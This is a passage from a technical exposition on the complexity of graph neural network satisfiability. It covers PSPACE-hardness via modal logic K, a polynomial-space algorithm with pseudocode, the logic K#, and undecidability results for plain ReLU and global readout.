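says that for each truth value of p there is a value of q that equals it. This is true, because q can be chosen after p. With the quantifiers in the opposite order, ∃q ∀p (p ↔ q) is false, since no single value of q equals both values of p. 3-SAT is the special case in which all quantifiers are "there exists".

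Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. It is in PSPACE because an algorithm can evaluate the rest of the formula for one value of the first variable, then reuse the same memory for the other value.

The hardness proof uses a formula to describe a machine that has polynomial memory and may run for 2ᵗ steps. The machine gets from memory state A to memory state B in 2ᵗ steps if and only if there is a state M that it reaches from A in 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps and from which it reaches B in another 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps. A universal quantifier over the pairs (A, M) and (M, B) allows the formula to include the shorter condition only once, whereas writing out both halves would double its length each time. After t halvings the formula still has polynomial length.

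Richard Ladner proved in *The computational complexity of provability in systems of modal propositional logic* (1977) that every problem in PSPACE reduces to provability in the modal logic K. A formula is provable in K exactly if its negation is unsatisfiable. An algorithm can swap its yes and no answers without using more memory, so K-satisfiability is also PSPACE-hard.

The proof turns a quantified Boolean formula into a modal formula that describes a tree. The root is at level 0, and a step from level i − 1 to level i fixes the value of the i-th variable pᵢ. If there are m variables and χ is the propositional part, the modal formula requires the following:

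- If pᵢ is universal, every node at level i − 1 has a neighbour with pᵢ and a neighbour without it, written □…□(◇pᵢ ∧ ◇¬pᵢ) with i − 1 boxes.
- If pᵢ is existential, every node at level i − 1 has at least one neighbour.
- Neighbours keep the values that are already fixed. For each j < i, every node at level i − 1 satisfies (pⱼ → □pⱼ) ∧ (¬pⱼ → □¬pⱼ).
- Every node at level m satisfies χ.

The tree only has to branch at the universal quantifiers, where both values must work, since one suitable value is enough at an existential quantifier. Schwarzentruber's version branches at every quantifier and selects the existential values afterwards, by putting alternating diamonds and boxes in front of χ.

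### Two quantifiers step by step

For ∀p ∃q (p ↔ q), the modal formula is the conjunction of

1. ◇p ∧ ◇¬p
2. □◇⊤, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true
3. □((p → □p) ∧ (¬p → □¬p))
4. □□(p ↔ q)

Condition 1 gives the root r two different neighbours, a with colour p and b without it. By condition 2, a points to a neighbour c, and b points to a neighbour d. Condition 3 copies the value of p, so c has colour p and d does not. Condition 4 then requires q at c and forbids it at d.

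| Node | Level | Points to | p | q | p ↔ q | □(p ↔ q) | □□(p ↔ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 1 | c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 2 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four conditions hold at r, so the modal formula is satisfiable. The values of p and q differ at a, but this does not violate condition 4, which applies only to nodes two steps from the root. The values of q at c and d are the choices of q for the two possible values of p.

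For ∃q ∀p (p ↔ q), the root needs only one neighbour, which fixes the value of q. That node must have one neighbour where p is true and another where p is false, and both must keep its value of q. At one of the two, p and q differ, which violates the last condition. So no graph satisfies the modal formula, as required, because the quantified formula is false.

With two quantifiers, the graph has five nodes. With 100 universal and 100 existential variables in alternation, the modal formula needs about 20,000 conditions for copying values, plus others of similar total length, and is still easy to store. But all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of the universal variables must occur at the last level, and each needs its own node because it gives the node a different colour. So every satisfying graph has more than 10³⁰ nodes, even if it is not a tree.

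The GNN that requires 2¹⁰⁰ red neighbours also needs a graph of this size, but a short certificate can describe that graph by giving one neighbour and the number of copies in binary. The nodes at the last level of Ladner's tree all differ, so counting copies does not shorten the description.

The condition on χ makes the problem PSPACE-hard, because deciding whether the existential choices can make χ true everywhere amounts to evaluating the quantified formula. Without this condition, the formula would still force an exponentially large graph, but it would always be satisfiable, so the size of the graph alone does not make the problem hard.

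### PSPACE-hardness for GNNs

The last step of the reduction translates the modal formula into a GNN that accepts a node exactly if the node satisfies the formula. If the quantified formula is true, the GNN accepts the root of the tree, which is a finite graph. If the quantified formula is false, the GNN accepts no node of any graph. Both translations take polynomial time, so satisfiability is PSPACE-hard for GNNs with truncated ReLU, even if they are outgoing-only and have no global readout. Benedikt and colleagues prove this using the description logic ALC with a single relation, which is K in a different notation.

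A satisfiability question about a feedforward network can be translated into one 3-SAT formula of polynomial size and given to a SAT solver. No such polynomial-time translation exists for GNNs unless NP equals PSPACE.

With small changes, the proof also works for several other kinds of GNN. Bidirectional GNNs include the outgoing-only ones, so checking them is at least as hard. On undirected graphs, a node's parent is also its neighbour, so conditions meant for the next level would also apply to the parent. To avoid this, we can give each level its own colour and replace "some neighbour" with "some neighbour with the colour of the next level". With plain ReLU, two rounds can compute the entry for ◇φ as ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − s)), where s is the neighbour sum. This equals 0 when s = 0 and 1 when s is a positive integer. Checking plain ReLU GNNs is therefore also PSPACE-hard. For outgoing-only ones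 without readout, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

The proof also works without counting. If a GNN takes the maximum over the neighbours instead of the sum, the maximum of their entries for φ is already the entry for ◇φ. Schwarzentruber cites a 2026 theorem by Schönherr and Lutz that GNNs with maximum aggregation express exactly the properties that basic modal logic can express.

Restricting the input graphs doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. Ladner's theorem covers every modal system between K and a stronger one called S4. In the graphs for S4, every node points to itself, and if u points to v and v points to w, then u also points to w. GNN satisfiability remains PSPACE-hard even if only such graphs are allowed as inputs.

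Halpern and Rêgo show in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic* that adding the negative introspection axiom to any system between K and S4 lowers the complexity of modal satisfiability to NP-complete. For graphs, the axiom means that if a node points to both v and w, then v points to w. All nodes reachable from the root then point to one another, so they have the same neighbours. Ladner's tree cannot exist in such a graph because it needs separate branches.

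### Modal depth and the number of rounds

The worked example has modal depth 2, and two of its four rounds collected messages from neighbours. In general, if the GNN evaluates all diamonds of the same depth together, the number of rounds that collect messages equals the modal depth. The other rounds only compute "not", "and" and "or".

Fewer such rounds are not enough for some formulas. The formula ◇◇◇p depends on colours three steps away, and a message travels only one edge per round, so a GNN without global readout needs at least three rounds to evaluate it, however long its vectors are.

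In Ladner's reduction, each quantifier adds one level to the tree and one to the modal depth. A quantified formula with 200 variables therefore gives a GNN with 200 rounds that use the neighbours. With this method, a GNN with three rounds could encode only formulas with a few quantifiers. A single step can fix a whole block of existential variables, since one neighbour can carry all their values. But for a block of k universal variables, a node would need 2ᵏ different neighbours, and a formula that lists them all is exponentially long.

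For truncated ReLU GNNs without global readout, satisfiability is NP-complete when the number of rounds is fixed at two or more. Membership in NP follows from the same algorithm that shows the general problem is in PSPACE. The PSPACE-hardness proof therefore requires that the number of rounds can grow with the instance. Feedforward networks are different, because their satisfiability problem reaches its full difficulty with one hidden layer.

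## Deciding graph neural network satisfiability in polynomial space

Some satisfiable GNNs accept a node only in graphs with more than 10³⁰ nodes, which are too large to store in polynomial memory. Benedikt and colleagues prove that, for GNNs with truncated ReLU and no global readout, an algorithm can decide whether a suitable graph exists while keeping only a small part of the graph in memory. Satisfiability for these GNNs is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, so it is PSPACE-complete. This holds for outgoing-only and bidirectional GNNs, and on undirected graphs.

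The proof first bounds the length of the numbers that a GNN can compute. It then turns the graph into a tree and limits how many different children each node needs.

### Finitely many values in each round

A node can have any number of neighbours, so the sums that enter the activation function can be arbitrarily large, but truncation leaves only finitely many results. In an example by Benedikt and colleagues, a GNN with one round and one colour, red, multiplies the number of red neighbours by 1/k. If k = 4, nodes with 0, 1, 2 and 3 red neighbours get the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and every node with four or more gets 1. In general, the k + 1 possible values are 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1.

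Writing down k takes only about log₂ k bits. For k = 2¹⁰⁰, the GNN fits on one line but has more than 10³⁰ possible values. An algorithm cannot list them all, but it can easily store any one of them, because each is a fraction t/k with t between 0 and k.

Further rounds make the denominators larger. If a second round also has the weight 1/k, it adds up multiples of 1/k and divides the sum by k, so its results are multiples of 1/k². In general, let qₜ be the least common denominator of all weights and biases in round t. After round t, every entry of every vector is a multiple of

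1 / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₜ)

between 0 and 1. Each qₜ is at most the product of the denominators in its round, and a product has at most as many bits as its factors have together. The common denominator after the last round is therefore no longer than all the denominators in the GNN's description combined. Every value that the GNN can compute has polynomially many bits, however large the graph is.

This argument works only with rational weights. Suppose a bidirectional GNN computes √2 times the number of red nodes that v points to, minus the number of red nodes that point to v. The possible results include √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, 2√2 − 2 ≈ 0.828, 3√2 − 4 ≈ 0.243 and infinitely many other values between 0 and 1.

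The set of values is also finite for every activation function that maps rational numbers to rational numbers and is constant below one threshold and above another. Benedikt and colleagues use this to prove that satisfiability is decidable for these functions if the GNN has no global readout. With global readout, the set of values is still finite, but satisfiability is undecidable for bidirectional GNNs. A finite set of values is therefore not enough to make satisfiability decidable, because an algorithm also has to determine which values can occur together in one graph.

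### Unfolding a graph into a tree

Without global readout, a node's vector after L rounds depends only on nodes at most L steps away, and we can rearrange these into a tree.

For an outgoing-only GNN, each walk of at most L steps from the marked node becomes one node of the tree. It gets the colours of the graph node where the walk ends, and its parent is the same walk without the last step. Take the earlier graph in which u points to v and w, v points to w, and w points to u. For two rounds starting at u, the tree has five nodes:

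- the root u;
- its children u→v and u→w;
- the grandchildren u→v→w and u→w→u.

The tree contains two copies of w. In the graph, w points to u, but the copy at the bottom of the tree has no children, so its vector after round 1 may be wrong. This doesn't affect the root, whose final vector depends only on the children's vectors after round 1 and the grandchildren's starting vectors. In general, a node at depth d has the correct vectors up to round L − d, so the root has the correct vectors for all L rounds. If the GNN accepts the marked node of the graph, it therefore also accepts the root of the tree.

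For bidirectional GNNs, a walk may also follow edges backwards, but it may not go straight back along the edge it has just used, because the node at the other end is already in the tree as the parent.

A tree helps because its branches are independent. In a graph, v and w might point to the same node, and an algorithm that examined v first would have to remember its choices for that node until it reached w. In the tree, v and w have separate copies of that node, so the algorithm doesn't need to remember those choices.

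The unfolding works because the GNN only has to accept one node. Benedikt and colleagues also ask whether there is a graph in which a given GNN accepts every node. Cutting a graph off after L steps could change the result for nodes near the bottom, so unfolding does not work here. They prove this question decidable by translating it into a logic with quantifiers over all nodes, but do not determine its exact complexity.

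### Few kinds of children

The tree has at most L levels below the root, but a node in it may have an enormous number of different children. To reduce this number, Benedikt and colleagues consider a node's history, which is the list of its vectors from round 0 to the last round that affects the root. Two children with the same history contribute equally to every sum at their parent, so the parent's vectors depend only on how many children it has with each history.

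Let n_K be the number of children with history K. For each round and each entry, the parent's history contains a value x, and the numbers n_K have to produce it. This gives one linear condition on the weighted sum that enters the activation function:

- if x is strictly between 0 and 1, the sum equals x;
- if x = 1, the sum is at least 1;
- if x = 0, the sum is at most 0.

The number of conditions equals the total number of entries in the parent's vectors, which is polynomial, but there can be exponentially many unknowns, one for each possible history.

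A theorem of Eisenbrand and Shmonin on whole-number solutions closes this gap. In the version that Schwarzentruber proves, there are d totals to reach, and each child contributes a whole number between −M and M to each of them. If some collection of children reaches the totals, then so does one with at most

2d · log₂(4dM)

different kinds of children. Fractions do not matter here, because one can multiply every condition by a common denominator. For ten totals and M = 2¹⁰⁰, the bound is 2,106 kinds.

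The proof replaces some of a node's children with others that contribute the same amount. Suppose there is one total, and children of kinds A, B and C contribute 1, 2 and 3 to it. A node with five children of kind A, two of kind B and one of kind C has the total 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. One A and one B together contribute as much as one C, so we can replace two such pairs with two children of kind C. The node then has three children of kind A, none of kind B and three of kind C, and the total is still 12.

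Such an exchange is always possible if the number of kinds, N, is above the bound. There are 2ᴺ sets of kinds. For each set, adding the contributions of one child of every kind in it gives d sums, each between −NM and NM, so there are at most (2NM + 1)ᵈ possible results. When N is above the bound, this is less than 2ᴺ, so two different sets give the same result. After removing the kinds that the two sets share, we can exchange one set for the other until some kind is used up. Repeating this brings the number of kinds down to the bound.

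Benedikt and colleagues combine this with a bound on the size of the solution, so that each n_K also has only polynomially many bits. They apply the result to the tree from the bottom up. At each node they remove the kinds that are no longer needed and copy the remaining subtrees as many times as the new solution requires. The node's own history stays the same, so nothing above it changes.

Every satisfiable GNN thus accepts the root of a tree of depth at most L. Each node in this tree has polynomially many kinds of children and at most exponentially many copies of each kind, so the whole tree has at most exponential size. Guessing the tree and running the GNN on it would take exponential time and memory, which shows only that the problem is in NEXPTIME.

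### The algorithm

An algorithm can save memory by checking the tree one branch at a time, as the standard algorithm for the modal logic K does. Schwarzentruber describes that algorithm as a recursive procedure that guesses which subformulas hold at each node. For every ◇ψ among them, it creates one child that must satisfy ψ and every χ for which □χ holds at the parent node. It checks this child with a recursive call, then reuses the memory for the next child.

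For GNNs, the algorithm guesses histories instead of subformulas, and it also has to count. The version below is for outgoing-only GNNs, where α bounds the number of kinds of children, β bounds the number of copies of each kind, and C, A and b are the GNN's weights and biases.

```
SATISFIABLE(GNN with L rounds)
    guess a history H = (H[0], ..., H[L]) for the root
    if the first entry of H[L] is below 1/2: reject
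    CHECK(H, L)
    accept

CHECK(H, r)                     // H = (H[0], ..., H[r])
    if H[0] has an entry other than 0 or 1: reject
    if r = 0: return
    S[0], ..., S[r-1] := 0      // running sums over the children
    repeat up to α times, or stop earlier:
        guess a history K = (K[0], ..., K[r-1]) for a child
        guess a number n between 1 and β
        CHECK(K, r-1)
        for t = 0, ..., r-1:  S[t] := S[t] + n · K[t]
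    for t = 1, ..., r:
        if H[t] ≠ trunc(C_t · H[t-1] + A_t · S[t-1] + b_t): reject
    return
```

If the algorithm accepts on some sequence of guesses, the guessed histories and numbers describe a tree whose root the GNN accepts. Conversely, if the GNN is satisfiable, the bounded tree exists, and the algorithm accepts when its guesses follow that tree.

At most L + 1 calls of CHECK are active at once, one for each node on the current branch. Each call stores a history, the running sums, the current guess and a counter, each with polynomially many bits. The n copies of a child need only one check, since their subtrees are identical. When a check finishes, its memory can be reused, and only its contribution to the running sums remains.

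The algorithm is nondeterministic because it guesses. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can solve the same problem with at most about the square of the memory, which is still polynomial, so the problem is in PSPACE.

The pseudocode by Benedikt and colleagues guesses all the kinds of children of a node at once rather than one at a time, which does not change the result. It also covers bidirectional GNNs, in which a parent is a neighbour of its children. Each call therefore also receives the parent's history and adds it to the sums.

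### A run on a small network

Consider a GNN with one colour, red, and two rounds. The first round divides the number of a node's red neighbours by 3, and the second adds the node's own result to those of its neighbours and subtracts 1:

a(v) = trunc(1/3 · number of red neighbours of v)

y(v) = trunc(a(v) + sum of a(u) over the neighbours u of v − 1)

The GNN accepts v if y(v) ≥ 1/2. Both a and y can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A history for the root has the form (red, a, y), a child's history has the form (red, a), and a grandchild's history is just its colour.

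The table follows one successful run. The two columns of sums belong to the node in the second column.

| Step | Node | Guess or test | Red neighbours so far | Sum of a so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | guess the history (0, 2/3, 2/3) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | root | guess 2 children with history (1, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | child | guess 1 red child | 1 | |
| 4 | child | test a: 1/3 · 1 = 1/3, correct | 1 | |
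| 5 | root | add 2 · (1, 1/3) | 2 | 2/3 |
| 6 | root | guess 1 child with history (0, 1/3) | 2 | 2/3 |
| 7 | child | guess 1 red child | 1 | |
| 8 | child | test a: 1/3 · 1 = 1/3, correct | 1 | |
| 9 | root | add 1 · (0, 1/3) | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | root | test a: 1/3 · 2 = 2/3, correct | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | root | test y: 2/3 + 1 − 1 = 2/3, correct | 2 | 1 |

The run describes a tree with seven nodes. The root has two red children and one uncoloured child, and each of these children has one red child. The algorithm stores at most one node per level and checks the two red children only once.

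If the algorithm instead guesses the history (0, 2/3, 1) for the root and then the same children, the test in step 11 gives 2/3 rather than 1, and the run rejects. To conclude that a GNN is unsatisfiable, a deterministic algorithm has to rule out every sequence of guesses, which can take exponential time.

### The logic K#

*A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) independently proved a similar PSPACE result for GNNs with integer weights by translating the GNN into a logic. If all weights and biases are integers, truncated ReLU can only output 0 or 1, so every entry of every vector is a truth value.

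Their logic K# extends the modal logic K by linear inequalities. The inequalities may contain #φ, the number of neighbours that satisfy φ, and 1_φ, which is 1 if the node itself satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. For example, the formula

(#musician ≥ 1) ∧ (#⊤ ≥ 3 · #tubaplayer)

holds for a person who has at least one friend who is a musician and at most a third of whose friends play the tuba. Here #⊤ counts all friends. Unlike first-order logic, K# can also compare the numbers of red and blue neighbours.

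To translate a GNN, Nunn and colleagues write one formula for each entry in each round. For instance, the entry

trunc(2 · p − 3 · [number of neighbours with colour q] + 1)

is 1 exactly when 2 · 1_p − 3 · #q + 1 ≥ 1. In the next round, the formulas for these entries take the place of the colours p and q. An entry can appear in many formulas of the next round, so writing everything out could make the final formula exponentially long. They avoid this by storing each subformula once and referring to it wherever it occurs.

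They then reduce K# to a logic for which Demri and Lugiez had given a polynomial-space algorithm in 2010. That logic needs formulas written out in full and does not contain 1_φ, so the reduction makes two changes:

- It introduces a new colour for each subformula and requires every relevant node to have this colour exactly when the subformula holds there. Other formulas can then mention the colour instead of repeating the subformula.
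- It replaces each 1_χ by a count. If χ holds at a node, the node must have exactly one extra neighbour with a special new colour, and otherwise none. The number of these neighbours then equals 1_χ, and all other counts leave them out.

Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, mentions a second proof, which extends the recursive algorithm for K. Checking each neighbour separately is no longer enough. Suppose a formula requires exactly two red neighbours, one that is not red, two blue neighbours and two that are not blue. Each kind of neighbour is possible, but the first two numbers add up to three neighbours and the last two to four. The second proof therefore counts the neighbours with each combination of properties, such as "red and blue" or "red and not blue". There are exponentially many combinations, but by Eisenbrand and Shmonin's theorem only polynomially many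 of them need to occur.

Rational weights cause a problem for the translation into K#. If M is a common denominator of the weights, the values after round t are multiples of 1/Mᵗ. The translation in Schwarzentruber's lecture notes expresses the sum of such values as

1 · #(value is 1/Mᵗ) + 2 · #(value is 2/Mᵗ) + … + Mᵗ · #(value is 1)

which has more than 10³⁰ terms for a single weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The notes list it as an open problem to find a logic that avoids this growth. The algorithm by Benedikt and colleagues does not have the problem because it computes with the numbers directly. Since the problem is already PSPACE-hard with the weights −1, 0 and 1, allowing arbitrary rational weights does not raise its complexity class.

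The advantage of K# is that it can also express specifications. Nunn and colleagues compare a GNN with a formula φ and ask whether the GNN accepts

- exactly the nodes that satisfy φ;
- only nodes that satisfy φ;
- all nodes that satisfy φ;
- at least one node that satisfies φ.

All four problems are PSPACE-complete for integer weights. For example, to check whether a GNN recommends only people with the property φ about musicians and tuba players, one translates the GNN into a formula ψ and tests whether ψ ∧ ¬φ is unsatisfiable.

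### A fixed number of rounds

The recursive algorithm needs little memory but may take exponential time. Each call of CHECK makes up to α further calls, so in the outgoing-only case the total is at most

1 + α + α² + … + α^L.

If L is constant, this is polynomial, because α is polynomial in the size of the GNN. The algorithm then runs in nondeterministic polynomial time, so satisfiability is in NP. Benedikt and colleagues prove this for bidirectional GNNs too, where α becomes 2α because nodes can have children in both directions.

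The certificate is the list of all guesses. It describes the tree by the kinds of children at each node and records the number of copies in binary, so it can be short even if the tree has exponentially many nodes. A polynomial bound can still be large, however. With the bound of 2,106 kinds from the earlier example, three rounds allow more than nine billion calls.

Since the 3-SAT reduction needs two rounds, the problem is NP-complete from two rounds upwards. With one round it is easy, because the GNN accepts a node if a single weighted sum is at least 1/2. If some colour of the neighbours has a positive weight, adding enough neighbours with only this colour makes the sum as large as we like. Otherwise neighbours cannot increase the sum, and it is largest for a node that has no neighbours and has exactly the colours whose own weight is positive.

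The theorem fixes the total number of rounds, but its proof also works if only the number of rounds that read the neighbours is fixed. A round that ignores the neighbours does not carry messages any further, so the tree needs only one level for each round that reads the neighbours. If the number of those rounds is constant, the tree has constant depth and each node still has polynomially many conditions. Satisfiability is therefore in NP even if the GNN also has any number of rounds that work on each node separately. The paper does not state this result, which is derived here from its proof. It is consistent with the result that feedforward satisfiability is in NP at any depth.

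The same is true of modal logic. A satisfiable formula of K holds at the root of a tree whose depth is the formula's modal depth and in which no node has more children than the formula has diamonds. If the modal depth is constant, the tree has polynomial size and can serve as a certificate. Nunn and colleagues show that a GNN for a K# formula needs only a number of rounds proportional to the modal depth. But their construction first rewrites the "and", "or" and "not" at each level into a standard form, which can make the GNN exponentially larger.

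### Limits on colours and vector length

Limiting the number of colours does not make the problem easier. K-satisfiability is known to be PSPACE-hard even for formulas without colours, a result Schwarzentruber gives as an exercise. These formulas contain only ⊤, the logical connectives and the modalities, and they use patterns of edges in place of colours. They can be translated into GNNs as before, so satisfiability is PSPACE-hard even for GNNs that ignore colours.

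These GNNs still have long vectors, with one entry for each subformula. Limiting the length of all vectors would correspond to limiting the width of a feedforward network. Such a limit does not help the algorithm above much, since the tree can still have L levels and branch at each one.

The problem is still NP-hard, even for one colour and vectors of length 4. This follows from the result of Bournez and colleagues for ReLU networks of width 4, although the derivation given here is not a published theorem. Their networks have a single input x, which encodes an assignment as n digits in base 4. A GNN can produce this input in its first round by multiplying the number of red neighbours by 4⁻ⁿ. Varying the number of red neighbours gives every multiple of 4⁻ⁿ between 0 and 1, including every encoding of an assignment.

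The later rounds ignore the neighbours and run the feedforward network on this number, with all values scaled down so that none exceeds 1. The network's output is 0 on some encoding if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 everywhere if it is not. The last round reverses the scaling and computes trunc(1 − 2 · output), so it accepts some node exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Only the first round of this GNN reads the neighbours, so its satisfiability problem is also in NP. If the vectors have bounded length but any number of rounds may read the neighbours, the problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. Whether it is PSPACE-complete appears to be open.

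## How plain ReLU and global readout raise the complexity

The polynomial-space algorithm for GNNs relies on truncated ReLU, which keeps every value between 0 and 1, and on the absence of a global readout, which lets us unfold the input graph into a tree. Dropping either restriction makes satisfiability harder, and in most cases undecidable. Benedikt and colleagues classify these cases for coloured graphs and exact rational arithmetic. The PSPACE result holds whether or not the GNN reads incoming edges, but in these cases decidability often depends on whether it does.

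### Values without an upper limit

With plain ReLU, a node can store the number of its neighbours, however large. The next round can add up these counts, so the GNN can count two-step walks.

A GNN with truncated ReLU cannot always do this. Suppose v points to two nodes a and b, a points to m green nodes, and b points to n blue nodes. The GNN must check whether v has as many two-step walks to green nodes as to blue ones, that is, whether m = n. With plain ReLU, every node counts its green and blue neighbours in the first round. In the second, v adds up its neighbours' green counts and blue counts separately and compares the two totals.

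With truncated ReLU, a and b can only pass on numbers between 0 and 1. Benedikt and colleagues prove that for every such GNN without readout, there is a number N beyond which adding green or blue nodes doesn't change the output. The GNN therefore gives the same output for m = n = N and for m = N, n = N + 1, although the correct answer is yes for the first graph and no for the second. The same holds for every activation function that is constant below one threshold and constant above another.

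### Outgoing edges only

For outgoing-only GNNs with plain ReLU and no readout, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete. It is NP-complete if the number of rounds is fixed. Benedikt and colleagues prove both results for all piecewise linear activation functions.

Unfolding the graph into a tree still works, because it does not depend on the activation function, but the numbers can become too long. In the algorithm for truncated ReLU, a node's history had polynomially many bits at every level of the tree. Without truncation, the length can grow from level to level. If a node's history has to satisfy d linear conditions and its children's values have B bits, the smallest numbers of children that meet these conditions can have roughly d · B bits. The node's own values can then be that long too, and they become the coefficients one level up. After L levels the length is about dᴸ · B, which is exponential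 in L but polynomial if L is constant.

The actual proof describes all possible histories with a formula from the existential part of Presburger arithmetic, extended by an operation called the star. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but no multiplication of variables. If φ describes a set of vectors, φ* describes all sums of finitely many vectors from that set, with repetitions allowed. For example, if φ is "x = 3 or x = 5", then φ* describes 0, 3, 5, 6 and every number from 8 onwards.

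The star matches what a node receives from its neighbours, which is a sum of vectors. After multiplying by a common denominator, we can treat all values as whole numbers. A history (x₀, …, x_L) is possible if and only if there are vectors y₀, …, y_{L−1} such that

- every entry of x₀ is 0 or 1;
- xₜ = ReLU(C · xₜ₋₁ + A · yₜ₋₁ + b) for every round t, with that round's weights;
- (y₀, …, y_{L−1}) is a sum of possible histories for L − 1 rounds.

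The last condition is a star around the formula for L − 1 rounds. The formula for L rounds consists of one group of conditions for each round and a single copy of the formula for L − 1 rounds, so its length is polynomial and it has L nested stars. Christoph Haase and Georg Zetzsche proved in 2019 that satisfiability for such formulas is NEXPTIME-complete, and NP-complete for a fixed nesting depth, which gives both upper bounds.

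The third condition is correct only because the GNN ignores incoming edges. Given any list of possible child histories, we can take a separate graph for each, add a new root, and draw edges from it to the nodes with these histories. These edges are incoming for the children, so they do not change their histories. Any combination of possible child histories can therefore occur.

For the lower bound, Benedikt and colleagues turn formulas with stars into GNNs. Take the question whether 11 is a sum of threes and fives:

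x = 11 ∧ (x = 3 ∨ x = 5)*

Each child of the root counts its red neighbours and tests whether the result is 3 or 5. Such tests are possible because, for every whole number t,

ReLU(1 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t))

is 1 if t = 0 and 0 otherwise. The child passes on its count and a mark, which is 1 if the test succeeded. The root checks that the counts add up to 11 and that it has received as many marks as it has children. It accepts if it has three children with 3, 3 and 5 red neighbours. Two children with 4 and 7 red neighbours also give 11, but neither sends a mark, so the root rejects. A formula with more nested stars needs a deeper tree, in which every level repeats this check.

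### Both directions

A root that only adds up its children's values gets 6 from both 2 + 2 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3. A child can compare its value with a constant in the GNN's weights, but not with a number that depends on the rest of the graph. If the GNN also reads incoming edges, the root can send its own count to every child, which is enough for multiplication.

Benedikt and colleagues give an example with four rounds. Suppose the root points to three children, two of which are red.

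1. The root counts its red children and gets 2.
2. Each child adds up the values of the nodes that point to it. Only the root does, so each child gets 2.
3. The root adds up its children's values, gets 3 · 2 = 6, and computes how far this lies above or below a given number a.
4. The root accepts if both differences are 0, so here it accepts for a = 6.

The GNN has multiplied the number of children by the number of red children. The method fails if some other node also points to a child. A bidirectional GNN can rule this out by summing the value 1 over each child's incoming neighbours and checking that the result is 1.

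To multiply the numbers of red and blue children, the construction encodes the product in the graph using green nodes. The root sends its number of red children to every child. Each blue child must point to that many green nodes, and every other child must point to none. The GNN checks this at each child, and the root then adds up the children's numbers of green neighbours. With two red and three blue children, it receives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The green nodes are needed because no fixed ReLU network can return the root's number for blue children and 0 for all others when that number can be arbitrarily large. Changing the colour entry from 0 to 1 would have to change the output by an unlimited amount, but the slope of a fixed network is bounded.

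GNNs that can add, multiply and compare can express polynomial equations. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, as the tenth of his famous problems, for a procedure that decides whether such an equation with integer coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no such procedure exists. It does not exist for solutions in the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … either, or for systems that consist only of equations of the forms

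v = 1,  v = u + w,  v = u · w,

because new variables can break every polynomial equation into such steps.

For each system of this kind, Benedikt and colleagues construct a bidirectional GNN with plain ReLU and no readout that is satisfiable if and only if the system has a solution. Satisfiability for these GNNs is therefore undecidable. Every GNN in the proof has 16 rounds, so the problem remains undecidable even when the number of rounds is fixed. For outgoing-only GNNs, fixing the number of rounds lowers the complexity to NP. The bidirectional problem is also undecidable on undirected graphs.

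### Global readout with truncated ReLU

Satisfiability is undecidable for GNNs with truncated ReLU and a global readout if they aggregate over both incoming and outgoing edges. The proof again uses Hilbert's tenth problem. The version below is slightly simpler than the one by Benedikt and colleagues, who use a separate copy of every variable for each equation and also represent addition by edges.

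Take the equation

x · y = x + y + 1

which has the solutions (2, 3) and (3, 2) in the natural numbers. With a new variable z for the product, it becomes the system z = x · y and z = x + y + 1. The number of red nodes in the graph represents x, the number of blue nodes y and the number of green nodes z. Let R, B and G be these three totals. The GNN tests three conditions:

1. G = R + B + 1.
2. Every red node points to exactly B green nodes.
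3. Exactly one red node points to each green node.

Condition 1 encodes the addition, and conditions 2 and 3 together encode the multiplication. Counting the edges from red to green nodes at their red ends gives R · B, and counting them at their green ends gives G, so G = R · B. Every graph that meets all three conditions therefore gives a solution. Conversely, from a solution such as (2, 3) we can build a graph with two red, three blue and six green nodes in which each red node points to three green nodes of its own.

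Three rounds are enough to test the conditions. Let g(v) be the number of green nodes that v points to, and r(v) the number of red nodes that point to v. In the first round, each node v computes

p(v) = trunc(g(v) − B), p′(v) = trunc(B − g(v))

q(v) = trunc(r(v) − 1), q′(v) = trunc(1 − r(v))

s(v) = trunc(G − R − B − 1), s′(v) = trunc(R + B + 1 − G)

The readout supplies R, B and G. All the differences are whole numbers, so p + p′ is 0 if g(v) = B and 1 otherwise, and the other two pairs work in the same way. The second round applies conditions 2 and 3 only to nodes of the right colour. Writing red(v) and green(v) for the colour entries, it computes three errors at each node:

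trunc(red(v) + p(v) + p′(v) − 1)

trunc(green(v) + q(v) + q′(v) − 1)

trunc(s(v) + s′(v))

In the third round, the readout adds up the errors of all nodes, and every node computes trunc(1 − total). The result is 1 if there are no errors and 0 otherwise. For the graph with two red, three blue and six green nodes, the first two rounds give the following values.

| Nodes | g(v) | r(v) | p + p′ | q + q′ | Error for condition 2 | Error for condition 3 |
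|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 red | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Condition 1 holds too, since 6 = 2 + 3 + 1, so the GNN accepts every node of this graph.

A graph with two red, two blue and five green nodes satisfies condition 1, because 5 = 2 + 2 + 1. If it also satisfies condition 2, it has only four edges from red to green nodes, so at least one green node has no incoming edge from a red node. At that node, q′ = 1 and the error is trunc(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the GNN rejects every node. Any other arrangement of the edges also produces an error, because 2 · 2 ≠ 5.

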